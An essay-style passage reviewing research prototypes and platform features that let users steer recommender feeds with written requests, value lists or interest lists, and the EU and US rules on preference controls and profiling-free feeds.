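The request had a weight of 0.995. The rankings were combined by interpolation, which suggests that engagement had the remaining 0.005. One place in the request ranking would then count as much as 199 places in the engagement ranking. Engagement could still affect the order in a catalogue of some 87,000 films, because two films might be 30 places apart in the request ranking and 10,000 apart in the engagement ranking. But the system the study tested relied almost entirely on requests, so the results don't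 show how people would respond if requests and engagement had equal weight.

Several participants asked for films like ones they already loved. One listed *Dune*, *Game of Thrones* and *The Lord of the Rings*, and another looked for something similar to his five-star films. They used the system to find unfamiliar films that suited their present tastes, and it seems to have been good at that. One participant kept her request vague because she didn't want to get exactly what she asked for. Nobody checked afterwards whether the participants watched the films or whether their tastes changed.

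### Describing a whole feed

*CTRL-Rec* adds a user's written request to an otherwise unchanged recommender. *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) lets people build a new feed on Bluesky, where anyone can publish an alternative to the standard feed.

Suppose the woman writes that she wants to learn about the Thirty Years' War from historians who explain things simply. A language model turns this into a plan with suggested sources, such as accounts, hashtags, searches or other people's feeds, and rules for what to include or leave out. The system collects posts from those sources, and a language model scores each post against her rules. She decides how much relevance, recency and popularity count in the final order, and she can change any of this later. The ranking needn't use her past clicks, although she could include popular posts or a feed that somebody else ranks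 by engagement.

Fifteen Bluesky users tried Bonsai in a study lasting several weeks. They found new content, filtered out irrelevant or toxic posts and separated what they meant to read from what usually caught their attention. Building a feed took more work than they were used to, and while some enjoyed it, others struggled with the mental effort. They expected more of a feed they had designed themselves and wanted to see how the system had interpreted their instructions before they trusted it.

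These findings are more informative about everyday use than the Letterboxd study, in which people used a film recommender for sixteen minutes, although people who volunteer to design a feed are probably keener than most. Typing a request took no significant extra effort in the Letterboxd study, but this doesn't really conflict with the Bonsai findings, because Bonsai requires much more than a sentence and people have to keep using the feed they design. *CTRL-Rec* takes up the Bonsai researchers' suggestion that people should be able to make small changes while they read, without returning to a separate set-up page.

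Participants' comments also pointed towards feeds that combine stated intentions with engagement. A company that earns money from attention would also have reason to prefer such feeds. El Malki and colleagues cite experiments in which Twitter users with chronological feeds saw about 38% fewer posts a day, and semi-chronological feeds cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. A feed built from someone's intentions should hold their attention better than a chronological one, but the company would want to know how much better.

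### Choosing values from a list

A system can offer people a list of values instead of asking them to describe what they want. *Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2025) presents a browser extension that reorders a user's X feed according to the values she chooses to see more or less of.

They began with 145 values from six published frameworks, including Maslow's hierarchy of needs and the list that Stray, Halevy and colleagues drew up for recommenders. They kept only values that a language model could recognise in a single post. "Compassion" qualified, but "Diversity of Content" did not, because one post can't be diverse. This left 111 values, which they reduced to 78 by merging those that tended to appear in the same posts.

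A language model labels each value as absent, weakly present or strongly present in a post. To check the labels, the researchers had five people label 30 posts for each of 12 values. The model's labels matched their combined judgement about whether a value was present 81.2% of the time, ranging from 68.8% to 100% across the values. People also disagreed with one another. On a scale from 0 to 2, the model's labels differed from the combined judgement by 0.45 on average, while individual labellers differed from the average of the other four by 0.61.

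In interviews, 12 people who tried the extension said they appreciated the control and became more aware of the values in their feeds. The researchers then gave 257 people either the full library of values or the values from just one framework. People with the full library could state what they wanted more precisely, and they chose a wide variety of values. This is good evidence for offering a long list of values, but it doesn't show how using the reordered feed over time would affect people.

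Farnaz Jahanbakhsh, who worked on Alexandria and on the audit of values in X's feed, led *Value alignment of social media ranking algorithms* (2025). *CTRL-Rec* describes it and Alexandria as systems in which people select values such as "knowledge" or "tradition" and a language model reranks the posts in their feeds to match. *CTRL-Rec* also points out that reranking can't do much when the initial pool contains little of what the user wants. For example, if X selects only celebrity news, choosing "knowledge" will move the most informative celebrity news to the top but can't add posts about history.

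A list of values doesn't restrict the woman to the ones she already holds. She could choose "knowledge" before she has come to value it for its own sake. But the list can't represent how she might come to value it, because the rule that removed "Diversity of Content" also removes anything that depends on the order of posts, such as starting with simple material and moving on to harder things.

A recommender could also infer a person's values without asking. *On the Same Page?* (Doting, 2026), a master's thesis on book recommendations, estimated readers' values by counting value-related words in their Goodreads reviews, and did the same for descriptions of the books that recommenders suggested to them. Standard recommenders matched readers' values weakly but positively, whereas Epstein and colleagues had found a negative correlation between people's stated values and what X promoted. Part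 of the difference may be that readers don't usually choose a novel in order to disagree with it, although the studies measured values in very different ways.

Adding the value profiles to the recommenders' input improved the match. Some improvement was to be expected, because Doting used the same kind of profile to judge the results. The profiles also came from old reviews, so they reflect the past as much as a log of clicks does.

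### A feed with its settings on show

MySky, a Bluesky feed formerly called GreenEarth, has a panel that shows users the whole ranking process and lets them adjust it. Jonathan Stray runs the project with the Georgetown researcher Renée DiResta. In *GreenEarth is now MySky*, Stray (2026) reported that the feed had more than 60,000 daily users in August.

The panel follows the stages of an ordinary recommender. A screenshot in DiResta and Kramer (2026), *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, shows a feed that takes 30% of its candidates from accounts the user follows, 20% from posts those accounts liked, 25% from authors and topics the user has liked before and 25% from popular posts. Raising one share lowers the others. The system then scores each post for engagement and for constructive qualities such as reasoned argument, curiosity and respect. By default, each of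 the two scores has a weight of 0.5.

Suppose an angry post scores 0.8 for engagement and 0.2 for constructiveness, and a thoughtful one scores 0.4 and 0.7. The default setting gives both qualities a weight of 0.5, so the thoughtful post ranks higher, with a total of 0.55 against 0.50. If the user lowers the weight on constructiveness to 0.3, the angry post ranks higher, with 0.46 against 0.41. The user can see both weights, and another panel explains why each post appeared.

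The designers chose constructiveness, and most people will probably leave the settings alone. DiResta and Kramer stress how powerful default settings are. Like Ekstrand and Willemsen, they think that every algorithm embeds values, and they propose showing people which values are in use and letting them change them. This partly addresses the worry about paternalism, but it doesn't help someone whose aim is unrelated to constructive conversation, such as learning about history, because the panel has no slider for that.

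AT Protocol's *MySky*, a September 2026 article by Stray, said that people would soon be able to describe their ideal feed in their own words. A language model would score each post against the description, much as in *CTRL-Rec*. The article also said that an earlier project, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, showed that feeds designed to bridge divisions measurably reduce people's hostility towards political opponents. That finding supports constructiveness as a default. The number of daily users shows that people want such a feed, but it doesn't show how the controls affect them.

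### Interests that clicks can't overrule

*CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Meta uses on Instagram and Facebook. A language model reads a user's recent activity and proposes interests in plain language. The system drops any interest that fewer than three events in her history support, and shows her some of the rest. She can remove any of these or add new ones, which don't need support from her history. The system stores her edits separately from its own inferences, and her edits take precedence until she changes them.

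In the paper's main illustration, a user removes "Reality TV" and adds "Painting". The lawyer in Brown's example could have made a similar change on the day she realised what she wanted, and months of watching courtroom dramas wouldn't have overridden that change.

The researchers asked 393 users about 7,261 interests that the system had displayed, and users rated about 88.5% of them accurate. The most common reason for rejecting an interest, given in 41% of cases, was that the user had viewed such content without being personally interested in it. Another 29% of the rejected interests had been passing ones. Interests rejected for the first reason make up nearly 5% of all those displayed, which is some direct evidence of how often a company is wrong when it infers interests from viewing. The true rate across everything people watch could be higher, because the system had already discarded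 the interests with the least support.

However, an interest can be accurate but unwelcome. The woman would have to agree that "celebrity gossip" describes her, but she might wish it didn't. An accuracy rating wouldn't record that wish, and she could express it only by removing the interest.

The researchers also measured whether Instagram acted on people's additions. Among people who then watched more than ten videos, an average of 79.6% of a user's newly added interests led to at least one matching video later the same day. A separate language model classified 87.2% of the videos shown for an added interest as being about that interest. For 82.6% of eligible users, such videos made up at least 5% of their recommendations.

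Guo and colleagues tested which parts of the system were responsible by randomly assigning users to versions with more and more parts switched off. With all three off, the share of new interests that got a matching video on the same day was 33.5 percentage points lower. Removing the extra weight in the ranking score lowered it by 8.7 points, no longer reserving places near the top of the feed by 11.1, and no longer searching specifically for candidates by 13.7. Removing the parts in another order might have split the loss differently, but these results suggest that a company would get perhaps a quarter of the benefit if it only added a request term to its ranking score.

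Removing an interest worked less completely. When the researchers also pushed down ordinary recommendations that resembled a removed interest, it reappeared 11.8% less on the same day and 24% less after four weeks than with the existing filter alone. Someone who removes celebrity gossip should therefore expect to see less of it, but still some.

People liked 11.55% of the videos that matched their added interests, compared with 9.90% of the other recommendations they saw. But they spent about 10% less time on each matching video and were slightly more likely to skip it within three seconds. This resembles the news experiment by Khambatta and colleagues, in which people thought better of the articles that matched their ideals but were less inclined to read them. It is also possible that people who had just added an interest pressed "like" mainly to train the system, and the matching videos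 may have been shorter. The comparison wasn't randomised, so it can't show which explanation is right. A company that looked only at viewing time would still conclude that it should show people fewer of the videos they had asked for.

### From a topic to an aspiration

The systems give users control over different things.

| System | What the user supplies | What it changes | Who has used or tested it |
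|---|---|---|---|
| *CTRL-Rec* | A written request | Which films compete, and their order | 19 people for eight minutes with each version |
| Bonsai | A description of a feed, with sources and rules | Every stage | 15 people over several weeks |
| Alexandria | Values to see more or less of | The order of posts X has already selected | 12 people in interviews and 257 in an experiment |
| MySky | Settings for sources and ranking | Every stage | More than 60,000 daily users |
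| CLEAR | Interests to add or remove | Which videos compete, their order and how often they appear | Instagram users in randomised tests |

CLEAR has the strongest evidence, but it represents only topics. It treats "painting" the same way whether the user is a professional, a beginner or someone who has tried twice and given up. A user could get more suitable videos by typing something longer, such as "painting for nervous beginners", but she would still get videos for nervous beginners two years later unless she remembered to change the entry.

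*CTRL-Rec* and Bonsai accept whole sentences, so people can state an aspiration in their own words. But both score items one at a time. Suppose the woman writes, "Help me work up to long history documentaries." The system might score a ten-minute film about a royal divorce at 0.50, a fifty-minute film about the Tudor court at 0.80 and a three-hour film about the Thirty Years' War at 0.95. If it ranked by those scores alone, the three-hour film would come first tonight and still come first next year. *CTRL-Rec* acknowledges that it doesn't handle requests about a feed as a whole, such as wanting half of it to be of one type. Her request is of this kind because it concerns the sequence of films over many evenings.

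She could do the sequencing herself by asking for short films in January and longer ones in June. She could also write a conditional request. *CTRL-Rec* gives the example of someone who doesn't want political content after 8 p.m., and notes that the system would need to know the time. Similarly, "show me longer films once I've finished three short ones" would work only if the system tracked what she had finished. The researchers didn't test requests like that.

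Another way is to combine her request with a prediction of her behaviour, much as energy-saving recommenders match the difficulty of a measure to a household's ability. *CTRL-Rec* mentions multiplying the request match and the engagement score as an alternative to adding them. If the service multiplied the match by her current chance of finishing each film, it might get the following scores:

| Film | Request match | January: chance of finishing, score | June: chance of finishing, score | December: chance of finishing, score |
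|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes, royal divorce | 0.50 | 80%, **0.40** | 90%, 0.45 | 95%, 0.48 |
| Fifty minutes, Tudor court | 0.80 | 40%, 0.32 | 70%, **0.56** | 85%, 0.68 |
| Three hours, Thirty Years' War | 0.95 | 5%, 0.05 | 50%, 0.48 | 80%, **0.76** |

The short film ranks first in January, the one on the Tudor court in June and the one on the Thirty Years' War in December. She never has to edit her request, because the service takes the overall direction from it and uses her behaviour to choose the next step. A celebrity clip that she was certain to finish would score only 0.05 throughout. The figures are invented and assume that she makes progress. If her chance of finishing the longer films never rose, the service would keep offering her ten-minute films, which she may or may not want. She might also finish a film without enjoying it.

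People pursuing an aspiration need a system that doesn't stop showing them relevant videos too soon, and CLEAR has some advantages over the more expressive prototypes in this respect. It counts how often each interest a user has added has recently appeared in the feed, and looks for more videos when one has become rare. In a randomised test, a new version of this process produced an 8.3% increase in the share of active interests for which people watched a matching video for at least three seconds. CLEAR also uses the count to prevent a single interest from dominating the feed.

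But CLEAR gives a new interest extra weight only temporarily, to help matching videos compete until the user's behaviour gives the ordinary recommender enough evidence to take over. That suits someone who already likes painting videos but hasn't come across many on Instagram. The woman, however, might skip most of her first documentaries. Her interest would stay on the list and could still prompt new searches, but the ordinary recommender would count her skips against documentaries.

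Her skips may also depend on the time of day. *Tasteply* (Choi and Lee, 2026) treats a person's taste as a mix of stable preferences and ones that apply only in certain situations. Its prototype shows the situational preferences as points on a map, and users move a cursor among them to change their Bluesky feed. The woman might have one point for tired evenings and another for free afternoons. One of the five people who tested the prototype suggested that a like or a click should affect only the preferences in use at the time. Then what she watched at eleven at night would not count against the documentaries she wanted on Saturday.

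The map was most useful to people who were exploring. A participant with a specific goal wanted to keep the feed at one point and saw little value in blending several. A more basic problem is that Choi and Lee build the map from posts the user has already liked, so it has no point for a taste she hopes to acquire. She would need to be able to add one herself, as Instagram users can add an interest even if they have no history of engaging with it.

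## Controls on large platforms, and the laws that require them

Few people will install a browser extension or design their own feed on Bluesky. Most will be able to tell a recommender what they want only if Instagram, Facebook, TikTok or YouTube lets them, either because the company sees an advantage in it or because the law requires it. Since late 2025, several of these companies have added controls that let users edit a list of interests or write a request in their own words. But the companies still combine these stated preferences with data on users' behaviour, and users often can't tell which takes priority when the two conflict.

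### Buttons and surveys

In October 2022, Facebook began letting users select "Show more" or "Show less" on some posts, as Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022) explains. The company has since renamed the options "Interested" and "Not interested". They appeared on posts only periodically. Thurrott's *Facebook Gives Users More Control Over Their Newsfeed* quotes the company as saying that "Show more" would "temporarily" raise the ranking score of a post and others like it, and that "Show less" would temporarily lower the post's score. Someone who pressed "Show less" on celebrity gossip might therefore see it return even if she still didn't want to see it.

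The company also had far less of this feedback than behavioural data, which included billions of examples from likes and other interactions. Meta (2022) explained that it had to train a model to predict people's preferences from fewer data points and then fit those predictions into its existing recommender.

Repeatedly asking a platform to show less of something doesn't always work. Tech and Social Cohesion's *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?* describes a case from *Algorithms of Trauma*, a 2023 report by the Panoptykon Foundation. A Facebook user with health anxiety asked more than 100 times to see less of the distressing medical content in their feed, and Facebook kept showing it. This single case can't show how often this happens or why Facebook kept showing the content. The user may have kept stopping at posts about illness because they were frightening, and this behaviour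 may have outweighed the requests.

Companies also use surveys, which reach people who never use the controls. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes asking randomly selected viewers of short videos, "How well does this video match your interests?" PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026) reports that viewers answered on a five-point scale, and that using the answers significantly improved both the match and user retention.

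This suggests that a company can ask people for their opinions, act on the answers and keep its users, whereas in the news experiment recommendations aimed at people's ideals received fewer clicks. But Meta asked about people's present interests, which is an easier question. The woman who hopes to enjoy history documentaries might truthfully rate a celebrity clip four out of five and a documentary two, so a model trained on her answers would keep recommending clips.

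Pinterest's surveys may come closer to measuring aspirations. Tech and Social Cohesion reports that the company asks users what they find helpful, beautiful or inspiring, and trains its recommendation models on the answers. A person can find a picture of a vegetable garden inspiring before she has grown anything. But she may also admire gardens for years without starting one, so Pinterest would need other evidence to tell whether its recommendations had helped her.

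### Lists of interests and written requests

The newer controls let people say what they want before they see a particular post. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm* explains the reason for them in a text apparently by Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram: people's sense of agency shrinks as software gets better at predicting what they want. The main feeds of the major apps now consist mostly of posts from accounts that users never chose to follow. TikTok worked this way from the start, YouTube switched in 2016, and X and Threads followed in 2023. Instagram began putting recommendations at the end of its feed in 2020 and mixed them into the feed a year later. According to the text, these apps would be much less important without such recommendations. So the company has no plan to give up its predictions, but the new controls let people correct them.

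Instagram launched its version, Your Algorithm, for Reels videos in December 2025. It shows users an AI-written summary of their recent interests and a list of topics. They can boost or mute these topics and add very specific ones of their own, according to Hypebeast's *Instagram Launches “Your Algorithm” Controls for Reels* (2025). Tapping one shows examples of the videos it covers, as Social Media Today reported, so users can check whether a topic such as "history" includes what they expect.

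In June 2026 Instagram extended the controls to its main feed, but users couldn't ask for more posts from accounts they followed, according to the headline of Bell's *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* (2026). This seems a significant omission. When Epstein and colleagues studied X, they found that the accounts people followed broadly matched their stated values, while the posts that X's algorithm promoted did not. If Instagram's users are similar, a control that favoured the accounts they had chosen might bring their feeds closer to their values without requiring them to describe those values. Later that month, Instagram began testing further ways for users to select the type of content they want, according to MediaPost's *Instagram Tests 'Real Time' Algorithm Customization* (2026).

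Facebook followed on 13 October 2026. Hutchinson's *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (2026) reported that users can add or remove interests through a chatbot prompt and give feedback on single posts. According to Postoria's guide for brands, *Facebook's Your Algorithm* (2026), users who select "Not interested" may get a follow-up question, which they can answer in their own words. Language models interpret what they write, and their recommendations can change within the same session. A month later, Hutchinson's *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (2026) added that a new interest receives extra weight for a limited period.

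Threads, which Meta also owns, has a feature called Dear Algo. In its original form, a user writes a public post asking to see, for example, more about the climate or less celebrity gossip. This works well for requests people don't mind sharing, but few would want to tell their followers that they are trying to drink less.

TikTok relies more on menus. Users can move a slider to see more or less of a category, filter out keywords or reset their main feed. YouTube has tested a prompt where people type what they want, and Elon Musk has announced a plan to let X's users ask its chatbot, Grok, to adjust their feeds.

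These controls make it easier to state a preference, but most of them represent it as a topic. Meta's survey research found that whether a video matches someone's interests also depends on its audio, production style and mood, and on the viewer's motivation. A sentence can express these differences, as long as the company keeps the whole sentence rather than just its topic.

### How much a request counts

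Meta combines users' requests with its existing signals, such as what they watch and like. Postoria notes that the company's October announcement gave no formula for weighting the requests and signals. Without one, a Facebook user who asks for documentaries and gets clips can't tell whether the company gave her request too little weight, misread it or had no suitable documentaries to show her.

Meta's general descriptions of its systems don't settle the matter. Its *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system* first describes predicting what a user will find "most relevant and valuable", and in the next sentence says these models help to select what she is "most likely to engage with". Those are different aims for anyone who regrets what she engages with. Similarly, the *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, written before the October controls, describes ranking posts by their predicted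 value to the user and personalising them according to her activity.

The most detailed public evidence on whether such controls work comes from Guo and colleagues, who describe an editable list of interests at Meta that closely resembles Your Algorithm. They found that most newly added interests led to a matching video on the same day. When Instagram's tool launched, Meta executive Chris Cox called it already quite powerful for steering recommendations, but gave no figures in that statement. No comparable figures have surfaced for Dear Algo or TikTok's sliders.

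It is also unclear how many people will use the controls. Tech and Social Cohesion rejects the view that users won't bother, citing the study of written film requests in *CTRL-Rec* and a 2021 study in which explanations and controls increased people's feelings of competence, autonomy and trust. Those results show that people can like a control once researchers have put it in front of them, but not that they will look for one while scrolling. Tech and Social Cohesion also suggests that platforms check in with users, perhaps once a month. This seems more promising because it would reach people who never open a menu and give them a regular chance to change old requests.

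### When later behaviour contradicts an instruction

Christoph Trattner, who studies news recommenders, asks what should happen when a user gives an instruction and then behaves as if she hadn't. In *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (2026), he imagines that a friend is having tests for a serious illness, and for two weeks you read everything you can about it. When the results are reassuring, you lose interest, but your feed may keep showing you material about the illness because the recommender treated your attention as a lasting interest.

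You could tell the platform that you no longer want such posts. Trattner worries that the platform may treat this instruction as one more signal, which later signals can outweigh. A simple calculation shows how that could happen even if the instruction never formally expires.

Suppose the video service has shown the woman 100 celebrity clips and she has watched 80, so it estimates her chance of watching the next one at 80%. She then asks to see no more of them. The service gives her request the same weight as 100 skipped clips, so its estimate falls to 80 out of 200, or 40%. That is high enough that the service still shows her some celebrity clips, and she watches 80% of those, as before.

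| Clips shown since her request | What the service counts | Estimated chance that she watches a clip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 watched out of 200 | 40% |
| 100 | 160 out of 300 | 53% |
| 300 | 320 out of 500 | 64% |
| 1,000 | 880 out of 1,200 | 73% |

Her request is still in place, but the service has gradually come to give her habit more weight. It also treats her failure to resist the clips as evidence that she wants them, when she may have asked it to remove them because she found them hard to resist.

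Trattner thinks an explicit pause or removal should stay in force for its stated period unless the user deliberately changes it. If a user pauses a subject for a month, reading one related article shouldn't end the pause. CLEAR, the system that Guo and colleagues describe, similarly lets explicit edits override its inferences, although interests that people had removed still appeared in their feeds to some extent. Trattner would let softer requests, such as "show less", adapt to later behaviour, provided the platform makes clear that they will.

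This seems a sensible division. People who block a subject for a month have accepted that they may miss something they would have liked, and they can end the block at any time. The case is less clear if the woman removes celebrity gossip and then searches for it by name every evening for a week. A search is more deliberate than watching whatever the app plays next. The service could let her find the clips, keep them out of her recommendations and ask whether she still wants the restriction. Trattner makes a similar distinction for news, where pausing recommended disaster videos needn't stop someone from finding a newspaper's coverage through search.

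Instagram lets people clear their recommendations and start again, but it then learns from their later interactions. That may suit someone who has already lost the interest her old feed reflects. If the woman still watches gossip clips when she is tired, however, the service will soon learn the habit again. She needs it to keep a record that she doesn't want gossip, and a reset only clears what it learned from her past viewing.

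Requests also need a clear scope. A programme about Princess Diana could count as royal history or celebrity gossip, and a user who has asked for more royal history and no gossip may not know which rule will apply. Trattner accepts that platforms will misclassify some items, and wants them to show how they have interpreted a request so that the user can correct it. Platforms should also tell her what will replace the content she removes. If the service replaces gossip with the most popular videos in the country, she may get a different kind of gossip.

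Trattner's rule is less helpful for someone with an aspiration, because it mainly concerns things people want to remove. A company can check whether it has honoured a request to remove celebrity clips by counting how many it still recommends. It is harder to say when it has honoured a request for more documentaries. Guo and colleagues checked whether videos matching an added interest made up at least 5% of a person's recommendations. One documentary in every 20 videos would meet that threshold, but the woman might easily scroll past it.

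Her behaviour might also conflict with the two choices in different ways, since she could watch a topic she had removed or skip one she had added. To stop her early skips from pushing documentaries out of her feed, the service could let her reserve one place in every five for them for three months, whatever she skips. Her behaviour would still help decide which documentaries fill those places.

Trattner also proposes testing these controls over time, by checking whether an excluded topic returns too early and whether "show less" makes a topic appear less often than in a suitable baseline. The baseline is important because feeds also change for reasons unrelated to the request. Suppose celebrity gossip falls from 40% to 30% of the woman's feed after she asks for less. If it also fell from 40% to 32% for similar users who hadn't asked, because a royal wedding had just ended, her request would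 account for only two of the ten percentage points.

As Trattner points out, passing such a test would show only that a control does what the platform promised. Researchers would need separate evidence that the control improves anyone's mental health. People who never open the settings would still depend on the default feed.

### Whether people would pay for a better algorithm

Companies have mixed incentives to follow stated preferences. Meta reported better retention from its survey model, which is a commercial reason to ask people what interests them. But Guo and colleagues found that users spent less time on each video matching an interest they had added, so a company that sells advertising might not want too many such requests. It might object less if users were willing to pay for recommendations that served them better.

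The economist Felix Schleef tested a version of this idea in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms* (2026), using the choices of 284 Americans who picked from ranked lists of lotteries rather than feeds of videos. Each lottery had set chances of paying $10, $5 or nothing. Because the items were lotteries, Schleef could measure in advance how much risk each person liked and work out how much each lottery was worth to them, which researchers can seldom do for the items in a real feed.

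One algorithm ranked the lotteries by their value to the participant. The other also considered what each lottery would cost a company that had to pay out the prizes. With both quantities on a scale from 0 to 1, its ranking score was:

score = value to the participant − expected cost to the company

Suppose a cautious man is equally happy with a certain $5 and with a lottery that gives him a 40% chance of $10, a 40% chance of $5 and a 20% chance of nothing. The lottery pays $6 on average. Under Schleef's formula, each is worth about 0.67 to him, so the first algorithm ranks them equally. The second scores the certain $5 at 0.67 − 0.50 = 0.17 and the lottery at 0.67 − 0.60 = 0.07, so it ranks the cheaper option higher. It still takes account of his preference for safety, but uses it to save the company money.

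Participants made ten choices with each algorithm. They saw the label "Algorithm 1" or "Algorithm 2" on each page, but Schleef didn't tell them how the algorithms differed.

| | Ranked for the participant | Ranked partly for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the lottery at the top of the list | 44.6% | 21.3% |
| Average time per choice | 17.9 seconds | 18.1 seconds |

With the company's algorithm, people chose lotteries about two places further down the list and still did worse, losing $0.57 per choice, measured by what the lotteries were worth to them.

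Schleef then gave each participant $1, which they could spend to change the odds of getting either algorithm for a final ten rounds. The odds started at 50-50, and each percentage point cost 2 cents, so spending the whole dollar guaranteed the algorithm they chose. On average, people paid $0.14 towards the better algorithm, enough to raise its chance from 50% to 57%.

Together, people's gains from the better algorithm, the time it saved them and the order in which they saw the two algorithms explained almost none of the variation in how much they paid. Schleef concludes that people don't reliably recognise or price a recommender that serves their interests, so offering them a choice of algorithms may not be enough to protect them. But platforms might still be able to charge for better recommendations.

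The results only partly support the first conclusion. Participants did respond to the difference between the lists, taking the top item twice as often when the better algorithm had chosen it. The price was also too high for anyone who cared only about money. Only one of the final choices could count towards the bonus, so if the better algorithm was worth an extra $0.57 per choice, each percentage point was worth about half a cent but cost two cents. Careful participants should therefore have kept their dollar, whether they gained a little or a lot from the better algorithm. A lower price would have tested more fairly whether people pay more when they have more to gain.

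It is also hard to tell from $0.14 in an experiment what people would pay for a subscription. Khambatta and colleagues' participants also named only a slightly higher price for news recommendations aimed at their ideals. Someone who badly wants to change a habit may pay more, as some people pay for a personal trainer.

Such a person would find the better algorithm harder to recognise than Schleef's participants did. Those participants had fixed preferences and could learn about each algorithm from ten quick choices. The woman's taste for documentaries may take far longer to form. If she judged two services after a week, she might therefore well pay for the wrong one.

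### A feed without profiling

European law already gives people some choice over how platforms rank what they see. The Digital Services Act is the European Union's main law on the duties of online platforms, and Trattner summarises two of its articles on recommenders. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders and any ways users can influence them. A platform that offers several ways of ordering items must let users reach and change that setting directly. Article 38 requires the very large platforms and search engines designated under the act to offer, for each recommender, at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling.

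Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. A feed can show the newest posts from accounts a user follows without profiling the user. On tablets, Instagram has a "Latest" view that shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, without recommendations.

A feed like this would help the woman because her late-night viewing could no longer determine what she saw the next day, and if she followed five historians, she would see what they posted. But it would also make no use of her wish to enjoy documentaries. A recommender that used her written aspiration to predict which films would suit her might itself count as profiling. So Article 38 lets her refuse a company's predictions about her, but it doesn't entitle her to better ones.

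That right does little for a user if the company keeps undoing her choice. According to Tech and Social Cohesion, a Dutch court ordered Meta to make its options without profiling easy to reach and to keep them on once a user selects them. The court called Meta's practice of switching users back a "dark pattern", a term for designs that push people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. Companies have a motive to switch users back, since people tend to use a service less when its feed is chronological.

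Under the ruling, a user's deliberate choice of one kind of setting should last until the user changes it. Trattner wants the same for instructions in general. European guidance on protecting minors goes further than the act. In 2025 the European Commission recommended that platforms offer complete and permanent resets, and that young users' feedback have swift, direct and lasting effects. The guidance isn't binding, but regulators consider it when they assess whether a platform is meeting its duty to protect minors. The Commission is also preparing a Digital Fairness Act, which Trattner sees as an opportunity to extend such protections to everyone.

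Schleef's experiment gives some reason to doubt that a choice between feeds will be enough, since people may choose badly. But his participants weren't told what the two algorithms were for, which is the sort of information Article 27 requires platforms to disclose. Schleef suggests studying how people's choices vary with what they know about the algorithms. Researchers could tell some participants that one list is ranked partly to save the company money, and see whether they then pay more to avoid it.

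### A duty to follow stated preferences

Some American proposals would require platforms to act on what people say they want. Tech and Social Cohesion says Minnesota has passed the Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act, which would require accessible controls for stating preferences and limit optimisation that ignores them. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's Better Feeds model bill is more explicit, though it is only a draft that legislators can adopt and doesn't itself bind platforms. It would require platforms to let users "expressly and unambiguously communicate their preferences" and to take all reasonable steps to make their output consistent with those preferences.

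The difference between these approaches is easier to see if we apply them to the woman's request for long history documentaries.

| Rule | What the platform must do | What it would mean for her |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Explain its main ranking parameters and how users can influence them | She could learn why she keeps getting clips and which settings might help |
| Digital Services Act, Article 38 | Offer an option without profiling | She could have a feed that ignores both her habit and her aspiration |
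| Better Feeds model bill | Let her state preferences and take reasonable steps to follow them | She should get more documentaries, if her request is clear enough |

The model bill's wording would work best for simple requests. "No celebrity gossip" is fairly unambiguous, and a regulator could check whether the platform had complied. "Help me become someone who enjoys history" is also a sincere preference, but it doesn't specify which films to recommend, how many, or what to do when the user skips them. A platform could reasonably argue that the duty doesn't cover this request. It might also comply without helping the user, for example by filling her feed with three-hour films until she gives up.

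A looser duty would cover more aspirations but leave the company more room to interpret them. If a platform could decide that a user who asked for history really wanted short, cheerful videos about kings and queens, it could describe almost any feed as consistent with her preferences. The law could limit this by requiring the platform to show its interpretation, as Trattner suggests, and to let her reject it.

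For people who never state a preference, the model bill recommends defaults designed for users' long-term value. It also recommends special protections for minors, including feeds that don't use profiling unless someone changes the setting. Defaults designed for long-term value raise the problem of paternalism again, although a company could reduce it by surveying a sample of its users.

The proposal also includes public holdout testing, which would allow independent evaluation of changes to a recommender. In a holdout test, a company leaves a random group of users on the old version and compares them with everyone else. This could help to enforce a duty to follow users' preferences. If a platform introduced a new way of handling written requests, outsiders could check whether people who asked for documentaries received more of them than similar people in the holdout group. If the law required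 the platform to follow requests, it couldn't ignore those from the holdout group, but it could keep handling them with its previous method. After several months, it could ask both groups whether they were still interested in the films they had requested and had begun to enjoy them.
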